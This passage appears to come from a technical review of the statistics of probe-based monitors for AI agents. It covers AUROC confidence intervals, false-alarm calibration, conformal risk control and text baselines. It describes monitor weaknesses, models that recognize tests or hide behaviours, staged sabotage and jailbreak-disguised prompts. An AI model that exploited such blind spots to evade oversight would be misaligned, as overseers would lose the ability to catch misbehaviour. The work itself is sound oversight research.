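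[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the probability that two random bad cases both score above one random harmless case, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the probability that one bad case scores above two harmless ones. With A = 0.58 and 20 independent cases of each kind, the standard error is 0.09, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.76. That covers a useless signal and one that many researchers would be glad to have. Scores from closely matched twins pin the AUROC down better, with a standard error of roughly 0.03 in the example, because the variation between tasks affects both groups equally.

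The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of cases in the smaller class. With 200 independent cases and a true AUROC of 0.58, the standard error is 0.04 if the classes are evenly split and about 0.14 if one class has only 5 cases.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) compared four detectors of false answers on two small language models. The detectors use a model's output probabilities or repeated answers rather than its activations, but the statistics are the same. Each model answered 200 trivia questions, and the two models got only 12 and 5 right, so every AUROC depended on very few correct answers. The 95% intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On the Llama model, the highest-scoring detector had an AUROC of 0.836 (0.75 to 0.91) and the lowest-scoring 0.691 (0.50 to 0.86), but the data were insufficient to establish which was better.

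The worst detector on Llama was the best on the other model, Qwen, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.80. This inversion could easily be luck, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four detectors would disagree with a given ranking at least this strongly. The data are therefore too weak to establish Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking inverts from one model to the other. They better support the paper's advice that developers test detectors again on the model they plan to use.

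A small sample also gives only weak evidence that a signal is absent. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studied whether language models reject impossible engineering problems, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Yang and Wang checked whether the stated load or speed alone revealed the answer, and found AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.57. With 20 impossible and 20 possible beams, an estimate of 0.57 has an interval from about 0.39 to 0.75, so the stated value could still reveal the answer to a considerable degree. They acknowledge that the sample size limits the sensitivity of their further checks. They call the possible and impossible problems twins but generated them independently, so a paired test would have been wrong.

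### Choosing the best of many layers

In a model with forty layers, a probe can be tested at each one. *P values and the search for significance* describes a similar case in which a researcher tests ten unrelated body measurements as predictors of blood pressure. Each has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For forty independent layers, it would be 87%. With 20 cases of each kind, the best of forty useless layers would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 on average. Neighbouring layers in a real model are similar, so a search across them gets fewer than forty independent chances.

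Searching for the best layer inflates the result less when there are more cases. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes to tell test prompts from ordinary use and reported that the best layer exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 in all six models they studied. They tested each layer on 100 prompts from a benchmark and 100 from real conversations. With that many prompts, the best of several dozen uninformative layers would reach only about 0.6 by chance. Random directions in the activations stayed near 0.5, so the separation is real. However, when the probe read the last token, one model, Nemotron, showed the separation only in its earliest layers, which the best-layer figure doesn't reveal.

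Researchers can correct for a search in several ways:

- They can choose the layer on one set of cases and test it once on another. Fayyazi and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by averaging probes from five depths.
- They can multiply each p-value by the number of tests, which is the Bonferroni correction. The paired p-value of 0.0007 becomes 0.028 after forty tests and stays significant.
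- They can use Holm's version, which is less severe. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant.
- They can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search and record the best AUROC each time. Comparing the real best AUROC with these allows for the resemblance between layers.

Counting layers is not always enough, because researchers can also reach significance from pure noise by excluding data in different ways or controlling for different variables, as American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* points out. For a probe, the choices include which token to read, how to combine token scores and which episodes to leave out. Registering the analysis in advance removes most of this freedom. Fayyazi and colleagues registered their main tests before the data existed and also report the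 tests that failed.

A probe must also be tested on different pairs from the ones it was trained on. Twenty pairs give forty sets of activations with thousands of entries each, and a linear probe can nearly always fit forty such examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Its accuracy on the training pairs is therefore no evidence that it has found a real signal.

### Why significant estimates tend to be too high

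Even a single properly run test exaggerates effects on average if it is reported only when significant. With 20 independent cases of each kind, an AUROC has to reach about 0.68 to be significant. If the true value is 0.58, only about 13% of studies reach that threshold, and their estimates average about 0.73. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.73 means catching about 7% of bad episodes at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2.1% for the true value. A significant result from a small, noisy sample is therefore not necessarily an especially strong one. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* describes the same bias in medical research, where choosing variables by their significance leads to overestimates, particularly in small data sets.

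The exaggeration can also make the next study too small. A team that relied on the AUROC of 0.73 would calculate that about 25 cases of each kind were enough for an 80% chance of a significant result. With a true AUROC of 0.58, the chance would be about one in six.

The remedy is to estimate the AUROC again on new cases and publish the result whether or not it is significant. Close pairing also helps, because it makes a significant result more likely. In the central example, about 97% of studies with twenty pairs would produce a significant difference, so selecting the significant ones hardly changes the average estimate.

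### Repeated runs are not new cases

Researchers often run the same cases several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Suppose a test on twenty pairs gives t = 1.0 and p = 0.33. The team then runs each pair with five seeds, gets almost the same scores each time and enters all 100 differences into the test. t rises to about 2.3 and p falls to about 0.02, though the team has learned almost nothing new. The team should average the five runs of each pair and test the twenty averages.

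Heidari and colleagues used ten seeds, each with a fresh sample of test prompts, but built the probe from the same 16 pairs of prompts every time. The spread of their results therefore shows how much the AUROC depends on the test sample, but not how much it would change with a different set of 16 pairs.

Large samples have this problem too. If the 9,287 episodes behind Fayyazi and colleagues' early forecast had been independent, the 95% interval would have been about 0.568 to 0.593. They kept related episodes together by resampling whole scenarios instead of single episodes, and got 0.553 to 0.608. About 2,000 independent episodes would give an interval that wide, although some of the widening may come from comparing episodes only within groups.

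A related mistake is to split one data set repeatedly into training and test parts and treat the results as independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* reports that the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test then give too many false positives. Nadeau and Bengio proposed tests in 1999 that avoid most of these false positives. The usual correction increases the estimated variance of the average result over J splits by replacing the factor 1/J with 1/J plus the ratio of test cases to training cases. With ten splits that each hold back a tenth of the data, a t-statistic of 3.0 falls to about 2.1, and the p-value rises from 0.015 to about 0.07.

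### A difference between groups and a prediction about one case

In *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015) examined why whole-genome studies had found many variants with a statistically significant link to complex diseases, yet these variants were of little use for predicting who would fall ill. They argue that significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the underlying distributions.

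Chernoff, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the theoretical error rate for prediction*, make the distinction exact. To assess significance, a researcher tests whether the distribution of a variable differs at all between ill and healthy people. To make a prediction, the researcher has one person's value and has to decide which distribution it came from. If both groups are equally common and both kinds of error equally bad, the best rule is to choose the group in which that value is more frequent. Its error rate is

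½ × Σ min(f_ill(x), f_healthy(x)),

where f_ill(x) and f_healthy(x) are the shares of each group with the value x, and the sum covers all values.

Suppose a feature of the activations appears in 55% of bad episodes and 45% of harmless ones. With 1,000 episodes of each kind, the p-value is about 0.000008. But the best possible rule based on this feature still misclassifies 45% of episodes (½ × (0.45 + 0.45)), compared with 50% for guessing. For the normal model with an AUROC of 0.58, the lowest possible error rate is 44%.

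Lo and colleagues add that good predictors can fail to appear significant. Suppose another team has reserved one of two computer clusters, and an agent stops one of them. If each cluster is equally likely to be reserved and equally likely to be stopped, then neither which cluster is reserved nor which one the agent stops is associated with a violation on its own, but together they determine whether one occurs. A researcher who tested these facts one by one and kept only the significant ones would discard both.

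The numbers in the study by Heidari and colleagues need careful interpretation, though it seems to be a clear example of a group difference that fails to predict single cases. After separating test prompts from real conversations, they took 1,000 test prompts and checked whether the probe's score predicted how strongly a judge model rated the output as showing awareness of being in a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of all six models.

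Most of the outputs showed no such awareness, which limits the correlation. If a share p of cases has the outcome, the rank correlation between a score and that outcome is approximately

√(12 × p × (1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5).

The low correlations do not by themselves show that the probe predicted badly, because the same AUROC gives a lower correlation when the outcome is rare. An AUROC of 0.70 gives a correlation of 0.35 when half the cases have the outcome and 0.15 when 5% do. For Qwen3-32B, the judge scored 5.3% of the outputs above zero, and the highest correlation, 0.188, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. For Nemotron, the judge scored only 0.17% above zero, so even a perfect predictor could not have had a correlation above 0.07.

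The comparison with random directions is better evidence. In four of the six models, the best random direction had a higher correlation with the judge's ratings than the probe did, and for Qwen3-32B that direction's correlation was 0.134. Heidari and colleagues could use the probe to distinguish one source of prompts from another, but it was little help in predicting which test prompts would lead a model to mention the test.

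### The case for small paired tests

A small paired test can still be a good experiment. If the researchers fixed the analysis in advance and used new pairs, p = 0.0007 is strong evidence that the scores respond to whatever differs between the twins. A high AUROC from thousands of unmatched episodes may instead reflect the type of task, so in this respect the paired result is better evidence. Pairing also reduces the sample needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, from about 200 cases of each kind to a dozen pairs in the central example.

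A signal can also matter even if it predicts individual cases poorly. When Heidari and colleagues pushed Qwen3-8B's activations along the probe's direction, toward the side that indicates a test, the average rating of the model's awareness rose by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction affects what the model writes, even though the probe's score is a poor guide to when the model will mention a test unprompted.

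When the paired effect is large but the AUROC is low, differences between tasks are obscuring a fairly consistent signal. A reference for each task, or a probe that responds less to the type of task, could then improve the detector considerably. If the paired effect is small too, neither would help much.

Such a result justifies a larger study on tasks not used in the first. About 200 independent episodes of each kind would usually be enough to confirm that an AUROC of 0.58 is above chance, and would narrow the confidence interval to roughly 0.52 to 0.64. Checking a strict alarm threshold requires far more than 200 harmless episodes.

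## How much data does a claimed false-alarm rate need?

To set a threshold that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, an overseer needs at least 299 independent harmless episodes. Guaranteeing at most 0.01% takes at least 29,956. A better probe does not reduce these numbers, because they depend only on how the overseer sets the threshold.

### From harmless scores to a threshold

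The overseer starts with a calibration set of harmless episodes kept apart from the training and test data. The probe scores each episode, and the overseer sorts the scores from highest to lowest and picks one as the threshold. Any later episode that scores strictly higher raises an alarm.

Suppose there are 100 calibration episodes and the false-alarm limit is 5%. Setting the threshold at the sixth-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% on these episodes, since five of them score above it. The true rate at this threshold is uncertain, because another 100 episodes would have had a different sixth-highest score. It has a 95% chance of lying between 2.2% and 11.3%, and a 62% chance of exceeding the 5% limit.

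These figures hold for any probe whose scores have no ties. For a randomly drawn harmless episode, the share of all harmless episodes that score above it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m harmless scores, its true false-alarm rate is therefore the r-th smallest of m such shares, which follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution with mean r/(m + 1).

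*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses this distribution to build in a safety margin. The true rate exceeds a limit α only if fewer than r of the m calibration episodes fall among the top-scoring share α of all harmless episodes. The probability of that is

Σ C(m, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from m. The overseer picks the largest r for which this probability is no more than δ, the accepted risk of exceeding the limit, which is 5% at 95% confidence. With 100 episodes and a 5% limit, r is 2, so only one calibration episode may lie above the threshold instead of five. Statisticians were using such order-statistic rules for other classifiers before anyone monitored language models.

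The margin reduces detections. The limit is 5% throughout the next table. The last column shows the result of applying the normal model to the average false-alarm rate for the probe with an AUROC of 0.58.

| Harmless calibration episodes | Allowed above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Bad episodes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | No valid threshold | – | – |
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
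| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 372 | 11 | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Unlimited | 5% of them | 5% | 8.7% |

An overseer with 59 calibration episodes can meet the claimed false-alarm rate, but it catches well under half of what the same probe would catch with unlimited calibration data.

### The smallest sample that will do

The strictest threshold the rule can choose is the highest calibration score. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m episodes missed the top share α. Each episode misses it with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

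m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction in the last step because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, the minimum sizes are:

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless episodes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

When the false-alarm limit α is small, the formula gives about 3/α harmless events. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Supporting the rate of 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson wanted for intrusion detection would take about 300,000 harmless events. At 99% confidence, all these numbers rise by about half.

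A company whose agents complete 100,000 episodes a day could collect 30,000 in a few hours, though it could not check by hand that they were all harmless. A few undetected bad episodes in the calibration set barely weaken the false-alarm guarantee. If they score high, they raise the threshold, which reduces both false alarms and detections. But at a limit of 0.01%, a single bad episode with a very high score could alone set the threshold, and the monitor would then miss every similar episode.

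Independent cases are harder to get. Ten runs of one task do not count as ten independent episodes if they all score alike, so Gao keeps only the highest harmless score from each case. What counts as one independent case depends on which tasks the claimed rate has to cover. New runs of the same tasks may be enough if agents will keep doing those tasks, but if the rate has to hold for new kinds of task, the number of kinds matters. The early forecast's AUROC of 0.58 came from 9,287 CAPE-Bench episodes, but these were produced from only 24 task templates, which by that standard are too few to support even a 10% false-alarm limit.

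### When a monitor should abstain

Gao's browser task had 23 harmless calibration cases, each a separate task template. A 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires at least 29, so the rule set the threshold to infinity.

If the team had set the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, there would be a 31% chance that the true false-alarm rate was above 5% and a 9% chance that it was above 10%. The lowest limit that 23 cases can support at 95% confidence is about 12%. At 90% confidence, a 10% limit requires only 22 cases. But if a team lowers the confidence level after counting its cases, the stated confidence no longer means much, so it should fix both α and δ beforehand.

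An abstaining monitor has a false-alarm rate of zero, and listing that zero beside other monitors' rates in a results table makes the monitor look excellent. Gao prints a dash instead. A measured zero also calls for caution. In the hidden-instructions task, the main probe raised no false alarms on 75 harmless test cases, but the exact 95% interval for its true rate extends to 4.8%.

While a monitor abstains, the agents it is meant to watch run without it. The overseer can meanwhile review a random sample of their episodes, which provides some oversight and supplies harmless cases for setting a threshold later.

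### How many bad episodes does a detection rate need?

Calibration uses only harmless episodes, so even a perfectly calibrated threshold may catch no bad ones. The detection rate has its own uncertainty, which depends on the number of bad episodes in the test.

At the 5% false-alarm limit, Gao's main probe for hidden instructions caught 2 of 38 bad cases, or 5.3%. The exact 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from 0.6% to 17.8%. If the true rate were 0.6%, the probe would catch two or more of the 38 cases only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.8%, it would catch two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval includes the 5% that random flagging would catch at this limit, as well as the 8.7% and 17% that the normal model predicts for probes with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.69.

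Gao decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 bad cases. When the test had fewer, Gao labeled the result insufficiently supported rather than run more cases until there were enough. Forty is a modest requirement, since 20 detections in 40 cases would still leave an interval from 34% to 66% for the detection rate. The table gives exact intervals for larger tests.

| Bad episodes tested | Interval if half are detected | Interval if 2% are detected |
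|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 0.05% to 11% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 1.2% to 3.1% |

For a strong probe, 100 bad episodes give a usable estimate. The right-hand column is close to what the 0.58 probe achieves at a 1% false-alarm rate. Random flagging at that rate would catch 1% of bad episodes, and it takes roughly 1,000 bad episodes to have about an 80% chance of showing that the probe catches more. If one episode in 1,000 is bad, finding 1,000 bad episodes in ordinary use would mean investigating a million episodes.

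Results can vary widely when a test has few harmless and few bad cases. Gao recalculated the hidden-instructions results using only the agent's first attempt at each case, then only its second, and so on through the tenth. At the 5% false-alarm limit, only four of these ten versions had enough harmless cases to set a threshold. At the 10% limit, all ten did, but the detection rate of a monitor combining text and activations ranged from 0% to 96%.

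### When the harmless episodes change

All these guarantees assume that harmless episodes during deployment come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A larger calibration set does not correct for a difference between the two distributions.

For the hidden-instructions task, Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases and a false-alarm limit of 10%. The rule set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which gave 95% confidence that the true rate was below 8.9%. On the test data, the main probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), when about four were expected.

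A 95% guarantee fails one time in twenty, so this could have been bad luck. Gao calculated the probability of 14 or more false alarms if both sets of cases came from one distribution, allowing for chance in both the threshold and the test, and got 0.17%. The main probes had six thresholds across Gao's tasks, and multiplying by six to account for them raises the probability to only about 1%. A monitor that used only text and other visible information also had too many false alarms, 15 in 75, so the problem was not specific to activations and probably came from the cases.

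Yet the two sets were about as similar as an overseer could hope for. They shared a benchmark, an agent and an attack, and differed in the users' tasks. A company that adds a new tool after calibrating should expect a larger shift. Some calibration cases also shared a user's task, so the 100 cases may have provided less information than 100 independent cases, which would weaken the guarantee further.

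A false-alarm rate can be low overall but high for one kind of work. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat application. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the 14% is very uncertain. Still, a guarantee for the average episode does not guarantee the same rate for people who use agents mainly for chat.

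A shift can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied robots that carry out spoken-style instructions and cannot refuse. The harmful instructions asked for ordinary kitchen tasks for bad reasons, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Three text classifiers screened the instructions, with thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. None flagged any of the 51 harmless robot instructions, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5.7%. When the harmful purpose was only implied, the classifiers flagged 0% to 6% of the harmful instructions, while human annotators recognized 82% of those they checked.

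Karne and Balaji then recalibrated the classifiers on harmless robot instructions. At false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, the robot still completed the task without triggering an alarm in 50% to 90% of runs with an implied harmful purpose. Most of the classifiers had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to bring that share below 50%. The chat thresholds were therefore part of the problem, but the classifiers also ranked the instructions badly, which changing the threshold can't correct.

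Recalibrating regularly is sensible, particularly after the developer updates the monitored model, but each new threshold has its own 5% risk that the false-alarm rate will exceed the limit. Over twelve independent monthly calibrations, the chance that at least one exceeds it can be as high as 46%. An overseer who wants 95% confidence for the whole year has to set δ at about 0.4% each month, which raises the minimum number of episodes for a 1% limit from 299 to about 550.

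### Staged misbehaviour and models that recognize tests

The distribution of bad episodes shifts too, and the overseer is less likely to notice. Real sabotage or deception is rare, so researchers usually measure detection on staged tests. A confidence interval from those tests accounts for random variation in the sample of staged episodes, but not for any differences between staged episodes and real ones.

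It also does not cover differences between the tested model and its successors. In UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent appear to be weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. Staged and real episodes may differ most when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

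Suppose the calibration episodes come from ordinary use and the bad episodes from staged tests. A probe that detects only the model's suspicion of being tested would have few false alarms and a high detection rate, but would be useless against real misbehaviour. An overseer can check for this by running harmless episodes in the same test environment. If the harmless episodes raise alarms about as often as the bad ones, the probe is detecting the test rather than the misbehaviour.

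This check does not show how the probe would score a model that misbehaves because it believes nobody is watching. Such a model might show more or fewer signs of concealment than one that suspects a test. Until overseers have caught some real cases, they can estimate the detection rate only for staged tests, however many they run.

### Conformal risk control

An agent's monitor usually checks every step, so the threshold has to allow for repeated chances of a false alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by calibrating on whole sequences of output. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a step's score crosses the threshold, and a harmless sequence counts as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses it.

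They set the threshold in two ways. Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the false-alarm rate on average. If F of n harmless calibration episodes raise an alarm at a given threshold, the method accepts that threshold when

(F + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit, and it uses the most sensitive threshold that passes. The reasoning is that a new harmless episode is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and F + 1 of those places lie above the threshold.

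Limiting the false-alarm rate only on average requires far less data. Nineteen harmless episodes are enough for a 5% limit, where the stricter rule needs 59, so the 23 cases in Gao's browser task would have been sufficient. If many teams each calibrated a monitor this way, their average false-alarm rate would be at most 5%, but any one team's rate could be well above that. With 100 calibration episodes, the method allows four episodes above the threshold, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 44%.

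The other approach of Schirmer and colleagues puts an upper confidence bound on the rate, as Gao does, so that only a small fraction of calibration sets lead to a rate above the limit. They suggest it for cases where even one violation would be serious and calibration data are sufficient. This guarantee is usually the more relevant one for an overseer with one monitor and a fixed number of reviewers.

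Both approaches require labeled calibration episodes that are exchangeable with those in use, meaning that every order of the combined episodes is equally likely. Exchangeability fails when the tasks, the users or the model change. Gao adds that exchangeability without independence is not enough for the stronger guarantee. Conformal risk control also assumes that the risk only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. This holds for a simple alarm because a stricter threshold never adds false alarms. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), a model may stop its computation early, and the risk could go up and down as the threshold moved, so the researchers had to use a method without this assumption.

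In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of threshold kept false alarms within their limits. One experiment monitored step-by-step solutions to maths problems, using a separate model to score each step. The monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more elaborate method that trains a statistical model for every step.

The researchers then replaced the separate model with a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the lowest probability the solving model assigned to any token in a step. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. Under the normal model, 50% detection at that rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, not far above 0.58. The guarantee on false alarms held for this weak signal too, because it doesn't cover detection.

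The same methods can limit missed detections instead if they are calibrated on bad episodes. With a weak signal, though, this causes a prohibitive number of false alarms. To miss no more than 20% of bad episodes, the 0.58 probe would have to flag about 71% of harmless ones.

### Extrapolating to rates nobody can measure

Some researchers propose extending the ROC curve to false-alarm rates too low to measure directly by continuing it as a straight line on logit axes, which plot each rate p as log(p/(1 − p)).

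Extrapolation is attractive when a direct measurement would take 300,000 harmless episodes, and it has worked in related problems. The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* estimates how often a model complies with a request it nearly always refuses. Its method mixes the model with a version that has lost its tendency to refuse, measures compliance at several mixtures, and extends a straight line through the logarithms of the rates. This predicted the rare failures as well as direct sampling with 20 times as many runs. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also found that extrapolating into the tail of a distribution beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, which generates more of the rare cases and corrects for their higher frequency, did better still, but it requires finding some of those cases.

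Two detectors' curves can nearly match at the false-alarm rates that were tested and still differ widely at lower rates. Take two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95, one following the normal model and the other a straight line of slope 1 on logit axes. At a 5% false-alarm rate they catch 75% and 78% of bad episodes respectively, a difference that a test with 100 bad episodes could not reliably detect. At 0.01%, they catch 8.2% and 0.7%. Some real curves also drop abruptly, as the jailbreak detector's did, and no line drawn from the higher rates would have predicted that drop.

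Gao avoids extrapolation and abstains where there is too little data. This is the right policy for thresholds that block actions or trigger reviews, because a wrong guess about the tail could multiply the number of alarms. Extrapolation is more defensible in planning, for example when a team is deciding which of several probes deserves a larger calibration set.

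## Does the internal signal add anything to what the text shows?

Fayyazi and colleagues' probe makes an early forecast just after an agent has read a prohibition, with an AUROC of 0.580. A classifier that uses only word frequencies in the transcript up to that point reaches 0.546, so the text alone provides more than half of the probe's small advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5.

An overseer who can already read the transcript needs to know how much the activations add. The usual way to find out is to compare the probe with a text baseline, a detector that gets only the text available when the probe runs.

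### What makes a text baseline fair

A probe should be compared with a baseline that gets everything the model has read and written up to the moment the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or hold back, gives its baseline only the prompt. Probes beat this baseline modestly before the model reasons and by much more after it has written out its reasoning, so the prompt alone does not determine the decision. But the written reasoning may already state the decision, and only the probe has access to that reasoning. An overseer who can read the reasoning therefore learns very little from this comparison about whether to add a probe.

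The baseline also needs the same training examples as the probe and a reasonable ability to use them. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tests detectors that stop an agent's episode early when it seems bound to fail. On a shopping task, a probe achieved savings of 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a detector using simple features of the agent's behaviour. Adding those features to the probe did not improve it further. This result is convincing for these simple features, but a language model reading the whole transcript might do much better than they did.

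Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input already achieves, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Some published results look much weaker when compared with those of a text classifier. Probes that inferred a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier using short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Some other probes far outperform text classifiers. Probes trained to detect true statements using comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 when tested on whether Spanish–English translations were correct. A text classifier trained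 on the same comparisons scored 0.49, because their wording contains no information about Spanish.

### An unlimited reader could do as well

A model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about an episode than the input does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes this point about sentences, using a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X is the input, H = f(X) the activations and Y the behaviour to be detected, then

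I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I(Y; H) is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about Y. For detectors, the argument is even simpler. Anyone with the full text and unlimited computing power could calculate f(X) and apply the probe to it, so the best possible text detector is at least as good as the best possible probe.

An overseer who has the model's weights can come close to this by running the transcript through the model again. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2026) measures how much difference the original activations make. After a user hinted at an answer, four models judged whether the person telling an online anecdote had behaved badly. The researchers trained monitors to recognize when the hint had changed the model's verdict. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that let the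 model answer a question about its own earlier activations.

With the original activations, the monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. When the researchers pasted the same text into a single message, which changes the activations, newly trained monitors still reached 0.95 to 0.97. Across all their tests, the original activations beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. The monitors' success therefore came mostly from having the same model read the text rather than from traces unique to the original run. The advantage of the original activations was often larger when rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint had made a difference.

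### Why a limited reader may still want a probe

Real overseers have limited time, computing power and knowledge. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that contains the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who can't break the code. Decrypting the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it lets a limited reader use the information already there. A language model's computation may similarly put information from the text into a form that a probe can use.

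*Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to measure this benefit. The researcher trains one detector on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together. The difference in their performance shows how much the activations add for that type of detector.

The clearest reasons to use a probe are that it is faster and needs less computation. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, a language model monitoring the agent read about 4,000 tokens per action and took 33 seconds per call. The probe checked an action in less than a tenth of a second, using about a billionth of the arithmetic. Even a probe that is no more accurate than a text monitor can be useful if running the text monitor on every action is impractical.

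Text can also be missing. A developer may withhold the model's reasoning from the company that deploys it, or an agent may not state its reasons. Oldfield and colleagues point out that future models may not write down intermediate reasoning at all.

The last reason is that a model's weights can contain knowledge the overseer lacks, such as whether a translation is right or whether the model has a hidden goal. The evidence is mixed. The literature review *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that access to model internals has helped less than researchers hoped when the transcript already settles the answer. But cases the transcript leaves open are also hard for probes. The review cites a test of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst when the transcript alone could not reveal the lie. It also describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden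 behaviours, on which tools that only converse with the model beat tools that read its activations. However, on BashArena, a second sabotage benchmark, one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes beat every text monitor they compared it with on the same steps.

### When a probe repeats the model's own decision

Some developers build probes for harmful requests, hoping that a model's activations will indicate harm even when the model complies. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 open models, using 38 ways of extracting a harm score from activations. It used activations from the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply.

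The test prompts were harmful requests disguised by slang, persuasion or jailbreak wording, and harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms that the user could "murder" in an essay. Every detector had been nearly perfect on ordinary prompts, so those would not have shown any differences between the detectors.

A model's own refusal also serves as a detector of harm, and it needs no extra computation. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives the median across models.

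| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Text classifier using word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
| Text classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model that reads the prompt | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

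Latent Guard is a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Here, a small separate model produces them.

At the end of the request, the probe did no better than a good text classifier trained on the same examples. Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught more than the refusal did, with a median of 44% against 32%. The two medians were taken separately, and the difference between them overstates the typical gain. The median gain within a model was 7 percentage points, with a clear gain in 12 of the 15 models and a clear loss in none.

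Much of this gain appears to come from reading the refusal decision itself, just before the model acts on it. To test for this, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. They calculated an AUROC for how well A's score picked out the prompts that A refused, and did the same for B. Suppose both scores measured only how harmful a prompt looks, and ranked the prompts identically. Since every prompt in this set that A refused is one that B answered, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would force an AUROC of 0.3 for B. The statistic

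Π = AUROC of A + AUROC of B − 1

is then zero. It is positive when each model's score follows that model's own refusals.

Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. A score that estimates how likely the reply is to open with a typical refusal word had a Π of 0.49. Across all 38 scores, every one with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusal, and none with a lower Π clearly did.

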